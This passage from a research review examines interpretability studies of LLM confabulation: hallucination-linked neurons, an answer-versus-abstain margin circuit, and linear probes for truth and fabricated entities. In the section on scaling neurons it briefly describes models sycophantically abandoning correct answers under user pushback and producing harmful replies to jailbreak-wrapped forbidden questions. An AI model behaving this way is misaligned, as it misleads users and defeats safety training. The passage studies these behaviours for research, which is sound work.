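Gao and colleagues chose the value of *λ* that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the second score to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other work. But because they chose the set partly for how little its suppression harms TriviaQA performance, it can't provide independent evidence that suppression preserves correct answers.

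### How well H-neurons predict false answers

For the evaluation, Gao and colleagues sampled only one answer per question and balanced true and false answers, so that guessing would score about 50%. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They used TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which contain general questions, BioASQ, which contains biomedical ones, and a set of questions about invented entities, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the accuracy of the H-neuron classifier in per cent, with the random-neuron baseline in brackets.

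| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
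| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three sets of real questions, the classifier was 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate with H-neurons than with random neurons in every model. That is a good result for so few neurons, but even the best accuracy on TriviaQA, 83.6% for Gemma-3-27B, means that the classifier misjudges about one answer in six.

The scores for invented entities range from nearly perfect to worse than random neurons. Llama-3.1-8B clearly fails, at 43.1%. These questions also differ from the classifier's training task. They have no correct answer, so the honest replies must be abstentions or corrections, and the classifier has to tell answers from non-answers instead of false answers from true ones. In Mistral-7B, random neurons are already enough to do this 80.9% of the time, which suggests that the two kinds of reply are easy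 to tell apart in that model by other means.

The classifier also reads the neurons while the model is writing its answer. By then the model has already written part of the false name, and a neuron may be responding to it instead of helping to produce it. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) avoids this problem by reading neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, very small sets of neurons still predicted factual errors on unfamiliar kinds of question. The study included no interventions, so it is unclear whether the model uses this information.

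It is unclear how far the prediction extends beyond short factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in six domains on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Some of their tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or spotting vulnerable code, ask the model to classify a text, and a wrong label is not really a fabricated fact. The drop is therefore evidence against a general signal of error, but weaker evidence against a theory of confabulation.

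### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activation of every H-neuron by a factor *α* between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged and 3 triples their activation. Because each neuron contributes only a tiny part of its sublayer's output, its CETT score changes almost in proportion to *α*.

They expected the effect to reach beyond factual questions. On their view a model that invents an answer is displaying over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. They therefore tested four kinds of compliance:

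- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, for instance about the feathers of cats, and the model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage containing false information and measures how often the model adopts it.
- In the sycophancy test (sycophancy being the habit of agreeing with the user), the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
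- The jailbreak test wraps 390 forbidden questions in prompts designed to defeat safety training, and counts harmful replies.

Compliance generally rose with *α* on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of *α*, raising *α* from 0, which switches the neurons off, to 3, which triples their activations, increases compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger. The curves were not always smooth. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy rose and then fell as *α* increased, which Gao and colleagues attribute to activations outside the model's normal range.

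The H-neuron study used random neurons as a baseline for prediction but describes no such control for the scaling, so part of the change may not be specific to H-neurons.

A more serious problem is that none of the four tests measures confabulation in the ordinary sense. FalseQA comes closest, but its questions are misleading, whereas a question about the director of *Three Colors: Blue* is not. Vaddi and Vaddi did measure the effect on wrong answers in three of their models, by switching off neurons they had selected separately for each domain. The rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. One possible reason is that other neurons carry the same information, so the model does not need any particular thirty-five neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four open models on medical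 questions and found a signal that they could detect well (AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86) but that was spread over many neurons.

### What the effect on sycophancy means for specificity

The neurons' effects on sycophancy and harmful compliance support the theory that they produce over-compliance, but count against the claim that they are specific to confabulation. A test of that claim treats sycophancy and harmful compliance as control behaviours. Suppose switching the neurons off reduced fabricated answers, sycophantic reversals and harmful replies by 5 percentage points each. Specificity to confabulation, as defined earlier, would then be 5/15, or about 0.33.

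Both readings may be partly right. The neurons may promote a general readiness to go along with a prompt, with confabulation as one result among several. In that case they could help explain why the model answers at all, but not why it invents a director's name, since a model can also comply with a question by answering it correctly. The neurons may instead support any substantive reply, true or false. To test this, researchers would have to scale the neurons' activations on difficult questions that the model gets right and count how many correct answers are lost. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control, and that the difficulty is reducing hallucinations without making the model less helpful.

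### Neurons that are already there before chat training

Gao and colleagues argue that the neurons arise before chat training, even though chat training rewards helpfulness and would be a plausible source of over-compliance. They applied the classifiers trained on the chat models, without retraining, to the corresponding base models, which they prompted with the question followed by "Answer:". The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and the Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA.

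They also measured the angle between each neuron's weight vectors before and after chat training, and ranked all the neurons by how little they had changed. An average neuron scores 0.5 on this ranking, and the least changed scores 1. The H-neurons of Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97. Those of the Gemma and Llama models averaged above 0.58, which is statistically significant but could be a modest shift.

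The two results make it likely that these neurons already exist before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about known-entity features, using a different method. Gao and colleagues link their finding to a theoretical argument that training on next-token prediction makes some hallucination unavoidable, because it rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true.

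The neurons' early origin fits less well with over-compliance, because a base model only continues text and has not been trained to satisfy users. If the same neurons separate its true answers from its false ones, they may reflect something simpler, such as how weakly the model has stored the fact. Their later effect on compliance would then need a separate explanation.

### A margin between answering and abstaining

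H-neurons distinguish false answers from true ones. Nguyen and colleagues instead study why a model answers when it should abstain. They call this "unsupported commitment" and consider it a failure of control, because the model answers even though there are signs inside it that the question is unanswerable.

They measure the decision just before the first token of the reply. Seventeen tokens count as the beginning of an abstention, among them "Unfortunately", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). Every other token in the vocabulary counts as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

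Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans toward answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so the shortcut works well for the models tested, but it would not work for every model. In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B opened nearly all its abstentions with "As of", and "As" is not among the seventeen tokens.

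Since the final state of the residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too. Let *d* be the output vector of the top answering token minus that of the top abstaining token. A component that adds the vector *c*ₖ to the stream contributes *v*ₖ = *d* · *c*ₖ, and

Δ = *κ* + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

where *κ* collects the terms that belong to no component. The calculation holds the final rescaling step fixed.

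In an invented example with two numbers per vector, *d* is (1, −1) and *κ* is zero. An early MLP sublayer adds (3, 1) and so contributes 3 − 1 = 2. A head in the middle layers adds (2, 1) and contributes 1. A late head adds (1, 3) and contributes −2. The margin is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the model answers, even though the late head moved the margin towards abstention. If the late head had added (1, 5) instead, it would have contributed −4, and the model would have abstained with a margin of −1.

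Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ has questions about things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 gives the model a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, one of which may be missing.

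The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 across the thirty combinations of model and benchmark (range 0.640 to 0.913), so the models do respond to whether a question can be answered. But they still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B.

### Finding the circuit with gates

Hundreds of components may contribute to the margin, and a large contribution isn't necessarily important, since it may be the same for every question. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues adapted causal head gating. Each candidate component gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The model's weights stay fixed.

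1. An optimiser adjusts all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those gates, the optimiser continues with an added pressure that pushes every gate towards 1.
3. Starting again from the gates of the first phase, it continues with a pressure that pushes every gate towards 0.

A component helps with the task if its gate stays above 0.5 despite the pressure to close, and Nguyen and colleagues call such components commitment-promoting. A component hinders the task if its gate stays below 0.5 despite the pressure to open, and they call these abstention-promoting. Components whose gates follow the pressure are irrelevant. To save computation, they screened 72 to 87 candidates per model beforehand. They kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of ten runs with different random starts.

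Every model had a sparse set of such components. The set made up a median of 5.2% of all heads and MLP sublayers, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma-3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma-3 4B. On average, a quarter of the set were MLP sublayers. Doubling the number of candidates changed the result by at most one component in the three models checked. The contributions of these components alone gave the same sign as the full margin in 88.4% of cases, and most disagreements occurred where the margin was close to zero.

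The names of the two groups can mislead, because the label depends on a component's average contribution on answerable questions minus its average contribution on unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it counts as abstention-promoting because the difference is −1.2. The converse case is more troubling, because a head that behaves like an ideal detector of unanswerable questions can count as commitment-promoting. If the head contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones, the difference is 0 − (−2) = 2, and the optimiser keeps its gate open.

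### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues describe a typical failure in which commitment builds up early and a correction arrives late and too weak. Their clearest evidence, which doesn't depend on the labels, comes from adding up the contributions layer by layer and comparing unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answered with those on which it rightly abstained. In both groups the sum rose through the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply where the model abstained, but where the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too late.

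The positions of the components also fit this account, but less closely. At 60% of the model's depth, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in all ten models. But the average separation between the two groups was 14% of the model's depth in Llama-3.1 8B and only 2%, less than one layer, in Gemma-3 4B.

The decomposition counts only what a component writes directly into the final state. An early head might detect that a question is unanswerable and pass that information to a late head, which then writes the abstention. The decomposition would attribute the abstention entirely to the late head, so the correction would appear to happen later than it did.

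Weak correction also explains only half of the errors. Averaged over the ten models, the margin favoured abstention on about 29% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the 27% of unanswerable questions on which it favoured an answer. Qwen-3.5 9B would have abstained on 45% of the answerable questions. If late corrections were generally too weak, most of the errors should favour answering. Instead, the corrections seem too weak for some questions and too strong for others.

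### Removing and amplifying the components

Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 17.1% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% in the opposite direction, as expected. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more often, although it should have made them abstain more. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. In Llama-3.1 8B, it changed 60% of decisions to answers and none to abstentions.

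Nguyen and colleagues explain that the commitment-promoting components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing these components lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average, and from 0.73 to 0.40 in Qwen-3.5 4B, whereas removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.069. This is less puzzling if some components labeled "commitment-promoting" detect unanswerable questions, since a model without them would answer more of those questions. The effect of removing abstention-promoting components also varied across models. In four of the ten, it led to more new abstentions than new answers, though the difference was negligible in one of the four.

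The effects of amplifying the components match their names better. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to up to three times their normal strength reduced wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by the same amount reduced those wrong answers to 19.7% and raised wrong abstentions to 41.5%. Each group therefore has the expected overall effect, even if individual components do not.

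Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. At the highest strength, amplifying the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated wrong abstentions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting group brought wrong answers back to about their original level in eight of the ten models. They conclude that commitment is a strong signal in its own right, while abstention is only a corrective one.

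This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. When a component's output is a thousand times too large, the rescaling step leaves the residual stream pointing almost entirely in that component's direction, and the question has almost no influence on what follows. The model will probably produce nonsense, which counts as commitment because any first token outside the list of seventeen counts as an answer. The same bias may inflate the number of new "answers" after ablation. Amplifying random components to the same degree would show how much of the asymmetry comes simply from damage to the model, but Nguyen and colleagues report random controls only for the ablations.

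### Using the circuit to decide when to abstain

The most practical result is an abstention policy. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable, and the system abstained when the predicted probability was too low. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A plain logistic regression on the same contributions beat the margin by 10.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from the contributions rather than from the neural network. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin.

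The policy also beat the margin on two benchmarks it had not been trained on, and the method worked in two larger models, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3.5 35B. This is good evidence that the circuit's components carry information about whether a question is unanswerable, and that this information partly cancels out when the model adds the components up. The evidence is still only about prediction, because the policy overrides the model's decision from outside without changing the circuit. The gain was largest on KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. Some of that gain may come from how the questions were worded, since wording gave away the recent events in Kazei's set.

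### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their study, which is that it covers only answers to unanswerable questions. It therefore excludes the standard case of confabulation, in which a question has an answer and the model gives a wrong one. The KUQ questions are about facts that nobody knows, and in the other two benchmarks the text given to the model lacks the evidence needed to answer. The same components may be involved in all these cases, but the experiments do not show this.

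Even within that scope, answering an unanswerable question isn't always confabulating. In one of the two cases Nguyen and colleagues use to illustrate the failure, Llama-3.2 3B was asked whether data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, and it replied that they could. The benchmark treats this as an open research question, but the reply is a reasonable opinion. The MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27 to a margin of +7.94, so this single component was enough to change the decision.

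In the other case, Ministral-3 3B read that many of Labour's key figures had not been returned to the Scottish Parliament. It was asked many of whose key figures had returned. The model wrote that Labour's had not, which nearly corrects the false premise but counts as an unsupported answer. The components in the circuit favoured abstention by 5.22, but the overall margin was +1.37 in favour of answering. The parts of the model that the search had discarded must therefore have added about 6.6 in favour of answering, which outweighed the supposed mechanism in this example.

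The two studies complement each other, but neither confirms the other. Gao and colleagues compared false answers with true ones and left abstentions out of their training data, while Nguyen and colleagues compared answerable with unanswerable questions and did not check whether the answers were true. Both worked with Gemma-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B, so it would be fairly easy to test whether those models' H-neurons lie in the circuit's MLP sublayers and whether scaling them shifts the margin. If the neurons lie elsewhere and scaling them does not shift the margin, then whether a model answers and whether its answer is false probably depend on different parts of the model.

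## The view that a direction in the model's activations marks fabrication

The searches for individual neurons and components could miss a signal spread so thinly across thousands of neurons that no single one matters. A weighted sum of all those neurons' activations can still reveal the signal, and this sum measures position along a direction. On the geometric view, activations that lead to fabricated answers lie on one side of a flat boundary, whatever the question is about, and moving an activation across the boundary changes what the model writes. The widely spread signal that Vankadaru and colleagues found on medical questions fits this view.

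Two recent studies make the best case for this view. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used questions about celebrities to find a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations. The same direction also separated real from invented proteins, airports and artworks, and shifting activations the opposite way made the model fabricate less. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a direction to flag invented names and dates within long texts, which worked much better than measures of the model's uncertainty.

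How much such results explain depends on whether the direction tracks the familiarity of the entity in the question, the truth of the answer, or the model being about to abstain. These properties usually go together. The model answers correctly about Michael Jordan, who is familiar, and abstains about Michael Batkin, who is not, so a direction fitted to examples like these could be tracking any of the three. In a case like *Three Colors: Blue*, the film is presumably familiar and the model answers, but the answer is false. A direction for familiarity or abstention would group this answer with the correct ones, and only a direction for truth would separate it from them. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for familiarity, and Nguyen and colleagues had a measure of abstention, so the geometric view has most to add if a direction for truth can be found.

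### Probes for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations at the last token. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) describe and reproduce the study in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. The statements covered six topics, and most of the false ones were made by swapping in a random wrong value, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. SAPLMA was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Its accuracy at the best layer of Llama 2 7B averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, and the reproduction got almost the same average. The same classifier was only 54% accurate on activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording alone did little to distinguish true statements from false ones.

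Accuracy was lower on sentences that a model had written itself. On 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B, it was at most about 64%, or a little over 70% after tuning the threshold. Servedio and colleagues object that random swaps produce absurd falsehoods, such as a zebra that moves by flying, whereas a confabulation is usually plausible. They built test sets of more plausible statements, some from the models' own answers to questions, and found that transfer to those answers was still difficult.

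In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction separating true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements whose truth or falsehood the models had very likely learned. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and its opposite) classified Spanish-to-English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. The direction tracked more than how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false, and probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of statements like this. Azaria and Mitchell's probes had also failed on negated statements, and training on statements together with their negations reduced the problem.

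These studies measured the truth of statements that the model reads. Orgad and colleagues (2024) moved closer to confabulation by training probes on whether a model's own answers were correct. According to Obeso and colleagues, Orgad's team found that the signal concentrates in a few informative tokens, such as those that state the answer. The probes did not transfer between question sets. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. These probes were nearly as accurate as sampling many answers and took far less computation, and their results on new tasks depended less on the choice of layer. But they measure uncertainty, and a falsehood that the model repeats every time has low semantic entropy.

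### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method subtracts one average from another. If *μ*₊ is the mean activation for true statements and *μ*₋ the mean for false ones, the direction is

*θ* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

The alternative is to train a logistic regression, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, do. With *N* activations *h*ᵢ, and labels *y*ᵢ of +1 for true and −1 for false, training chooses the direction *θ* and offset *b* that minimise

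(1/*N*) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*θ* · *h*ᵢ + *b*))) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. The second keeps the weights small.

Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree when something other than truth also moves the activations. Suppose an activation has two entries, true and false statements on the same topic differ by (2, 0), and the topic adds either (3, 3) or (−3, −3). Two true statements, one on each topic, could then lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and two false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of truth. But this direction can't separate the true statements from the false ones, because it uses only the first entry, and no threshold puts 4 and −2 on one side and 2 and −4 on the other. Logistic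 regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), which scores both true statements 1 and both false ones −1, because subtracting the second entry cancels the effect of the topic.

For steering, though, (2, 0) works better than (1, −1). Adding (2, 0) to (2, 3), the activation of a false statement, gives (4, 3), the activation of a true statement on the same topic. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (3, 2), which the probe scores as true although no statement in the example has that activation.

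Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern in LLaMA-2. They gave the model a few translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a false translation, and shifted the activations at the end of the false statement along each direction. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one. Among directions derived from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

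One result weakens this interpretation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed as the difference in mean activations between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, though the text contained no true or false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these translations. Pushing activations along a direction can therefore change whether the model labels a statement true or false, even if the direction doesn't track truth itself.

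### Real and invented entities

Ardoin and colleagues wanted confabulation to arise without special prompting. They wrote about 1,500 questions in eight categories (English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture), and in each category some questions concerned real entities and others invented ones, such as the word "Brindish". They checked the invented names with a search engine. Their main model was the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and they extracted the direction in four steps:

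1. They recorded the activation at layer 14, a vector of 4,096 numbers, just before the model wrote its first token.
2. They reduced each vector to two numbers with sparse principal component analysis, which finds combinations of a limited number of entries along which the activations vary most.
3. They averaged these pairs of numbers for the real entities and for the invented ones.
4. They converted both averages back to 4,096 numbers and subtracted one from the other.

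The result is in effect a difference of means, restricted to the two sparse components.

To test the direction as a detector, Ardoin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the two numbers from one category and applied it to the others. When trained on celebrities, it correctly classified 95.8% of the other questions as being about real or invented entities. Training on culture gave 94.6%, proteins 93.9%, airports 74.3%, and medical questions 51.2%, which is no better than guessing. They point out that principal component analysis ignores the labels, so in some categories it may pick up variation unrelated to fabrication.

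They then added the celebrity direction to the activations while the model answered questions from the other categories, with strengths from −8 to 8. Without steering, the model listed headaches and numbness as early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented illness. When pushed towards the real-entity side, it replied that no such disorder exists. Fabrication about invented entities fell steadily as this push grew stronger. With a strong push the other way, it rose and then began to fall, possibly because the noise was disrupting the text. They report these rates only as curves, without averages.

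The model still gave information about real entities at moderate strengths, but started to deny knowing them at extreme ones. To measure damage to the model's output, Ardoin and colleagues counted incoherent replies at strengths from −16 to −8. The sparse direction caused less incoherence than an ordinary difference-of-means direction for the same reduction in fabrication.

The method also worked in two Qwen2.5 models, and the larger one, with 14 billion parameters, showed fewer side effects on real entities. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers, only the protein direction transferred well to the other categories, with 82% accuracy.

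The direction does change the model's behaviour, but the dataset labels answers by whether the entity exists, not whether the answer is true. When asked about an invented film, *Echoes of a Silent Moon*, Llama replied that there was no evidence of it, yet this abstention is in the "confabulation" half of the dataset. When asked about the real airport at Hangzhou, it claimed over 1.5 million passengers a day. This answer is in the "factual" half, even though it implies about 550 million passengers a year, several times what any airport handles.

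The steering test has a similar gap. The automatic judge checked only whether a reply gave information about the entity or admitted ignorance, so it would not have detected steering that replaced true facts about real people with false ones. The study therefore measured familiarity when extracting the direction and abstention when steering with it.

Ardoin and colleagues argue that the direction is more than a signal of familiarity. When they extracted directions from questions that need no knowledge, such as the last letter of a celebrity's name, the classifier fell to about 50% on the other categories. They reason that if the direction only marked unfamiliar names, it should have appeared in these questions too. But directions extracted from medical questions, which do need knowledge, also gave about 50%, although in Qwen2.5-7B the medical direction transferred with 92% accuracy. A score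 near chance may therefore only show that the extraction missed the signal. The study also doesn't report a classifier trained on the text of the questions alone, the control that Kazei built into the question set ConfabQA. Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may combine several things, such as an unknown topic and a creative style.

### Fabricated names in long texts

Obeso and colleagues went beyond short questions by asking models for detailed accounts of scientific topics, famous people, court cases and academic literature. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked the names, dates, places and citations in each text and checked each one. A human agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

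The probe gives every token *i* a probability of belonging to a fabricated entity,

*p*ᵢ = *σ*(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

where *h*ᵢ is the activation about 95% of the way through the layers and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. This matters because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. During training, the emphasis therefore shifts gradually from every token in the entity to the highest-scoring one.

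The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical texts | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the first figure to 0.90, but a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine entities still catches only about 70% of the fabricated ones. Having the system stop and abstain at the first suspicious token meaningfully reduced false answers, but also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

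Probes also transferred better from long texts to short answers than the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA when tested on TriviaQA. When tested on long texts, probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring whether what a model writes is true. But Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as fabricated if the search found too little information to decide. This must have mislabeled some real but obscure entities, so the probe may partly have learned to detect obscurity. The probe's success on mathematics is surprising because its training data contained no mathematics, and it suggests a broader signal of correctness. But a solution's score is the highest score of any token in it, so longer solutions have more chances to score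 high. If harder problems lead to longer solutions and more mistakes, length could account for some of the success.

It is also doubtful that the signal reflects how the model produced the falsehood. When Obeso and colleagues gave one model texts written by another, its probe, which included the additional weights, was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 worse than on its own texts. Because the reading model had not produced the false name, its activations could not contain a trace of the process that did, only something like an assessment of the text. Larger models were better detectors, and smaller models' fabrications were easier to catch, which would make sense if detection depends on the knowledge stored in the reading model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also scored texts from six models with a probe on a separate observer model, though the errors there were contradictions of a source document rather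 than confabulations.

### Whether the directions transfer

A direction for confabulation in general should work on questions unlike those used to find it. Azizian and colleagues tested this with probes for whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets and mainly Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, but the biology and mathematics probes did not generalize in this way. The researchers count any answer that isn't correct as wrong, which would include abstentions, so even these probes may conflate whether an answer is true with whether the model abstained.

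The directions for most pairs of datasets had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. That is generous, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would be very close to 90. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the ordinary cosine is also the wrong measure, because it counts differences along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. They weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

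cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5), for example, look almost opposite because their ordinary cosine is −24/26, or about −0.92. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' weighted cosine is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, and their outputs mostly agree. In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

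Ying and colleagues trained probes on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction, or in ethics (where "true" meant acceptable behaviour). Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The base model represented sycophantic lies more like the other types, so chat training seems to separate them. The probes' failure fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' proposal that confabulation and sycophancy share a cause, which Gao and colleagues tested partly in the same model.

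A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones, and that training on one domain often fails to find the general ones. Azizian and colleagues also got good results when they trained on all seven datasets, but adding up the seven separate probes worked well too. Suppose errors in trivia show up only in the first entry of an activation, errors in biology in the second and errors in arithmetic in the third. The direction (1, 1, 1) then detects all of them, even if nothing in the model combines the three. A probe that does well on every domain after training on all of them is therefore weak evidence for a common signal. Success on a domain left out of training is better evidence, and when Azizian and colleagues left one dataset out, performance on it dropped substantially.

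Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained its own method and a linear probe on two of three question sets in Qwen3 models, and neither transferred reliably to the third. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer depends on the prompt. Probes from one arithmetic task transferred only weakly to factual statements, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to assess whether a statement was true. Ordinary questions, such as who directed a film, do not include that instruction. *TriLens* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.848 across pairs of different benchmarks, against 0.678 for SAPLMA. Its detector uses the model's uncertainty at each layer, so it does not depend on a single direction for truth.

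Transfer between models can also mean applying one model's probe directly to another's activations. *CHORD* (2026) tried this with three models of about 8 billion parameters, and difference-of-means probes, semantic entropy probes and SAPLMA all fell to near-chance performance. This result is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because separately trained models can compute the same thing in different coordinates.

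Of all these directions, the one trained only on celebrities transferred most cleanly, and its labels followed familiarity. Directions for the truth of a model's own answers have worked less consistently, and there is little evidence that they control the answers. Ying and colleagues tested for such control in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On 1,024 short factual questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along single-domain directions raised the log of the ratio by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%. Steering made almost no difference when the model already preferred the wrong answer, which is the situation closest to confabulation.

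## The view that fabrication is ordinary answering with the fact missing

Steering along truth directions may do so little to wrong answers because no part of the network is dedicated to producing falsehoods, so steering has nothing to remove. On this view, a model names the wrong director by the same process it uses to name the right one, but the fact that should have decided the answer is missing or too weak. The words "who directed" still raise the scores of directors' names, the film's title may still raise the scores of people who worked in France, and the model writes the name with the highest score.

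Abstaining should look different, because something in the model's activations must make it start another kind of reply. The view therefore predicts that researchers will find a direction or feature that signals that the model is about to abstain and helps cause it to do so, but no counterpart for confabulation. Confabulations could still be detectable even if nothing in the model specialises in fabrication, because a missing fact may leave a trace that a probe could pick up, such as a weaker contribution from the name in the question.

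Kazei makes the most detailed case for the asymmetry, working mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B for comparison.

### Obscure questions and recent ones

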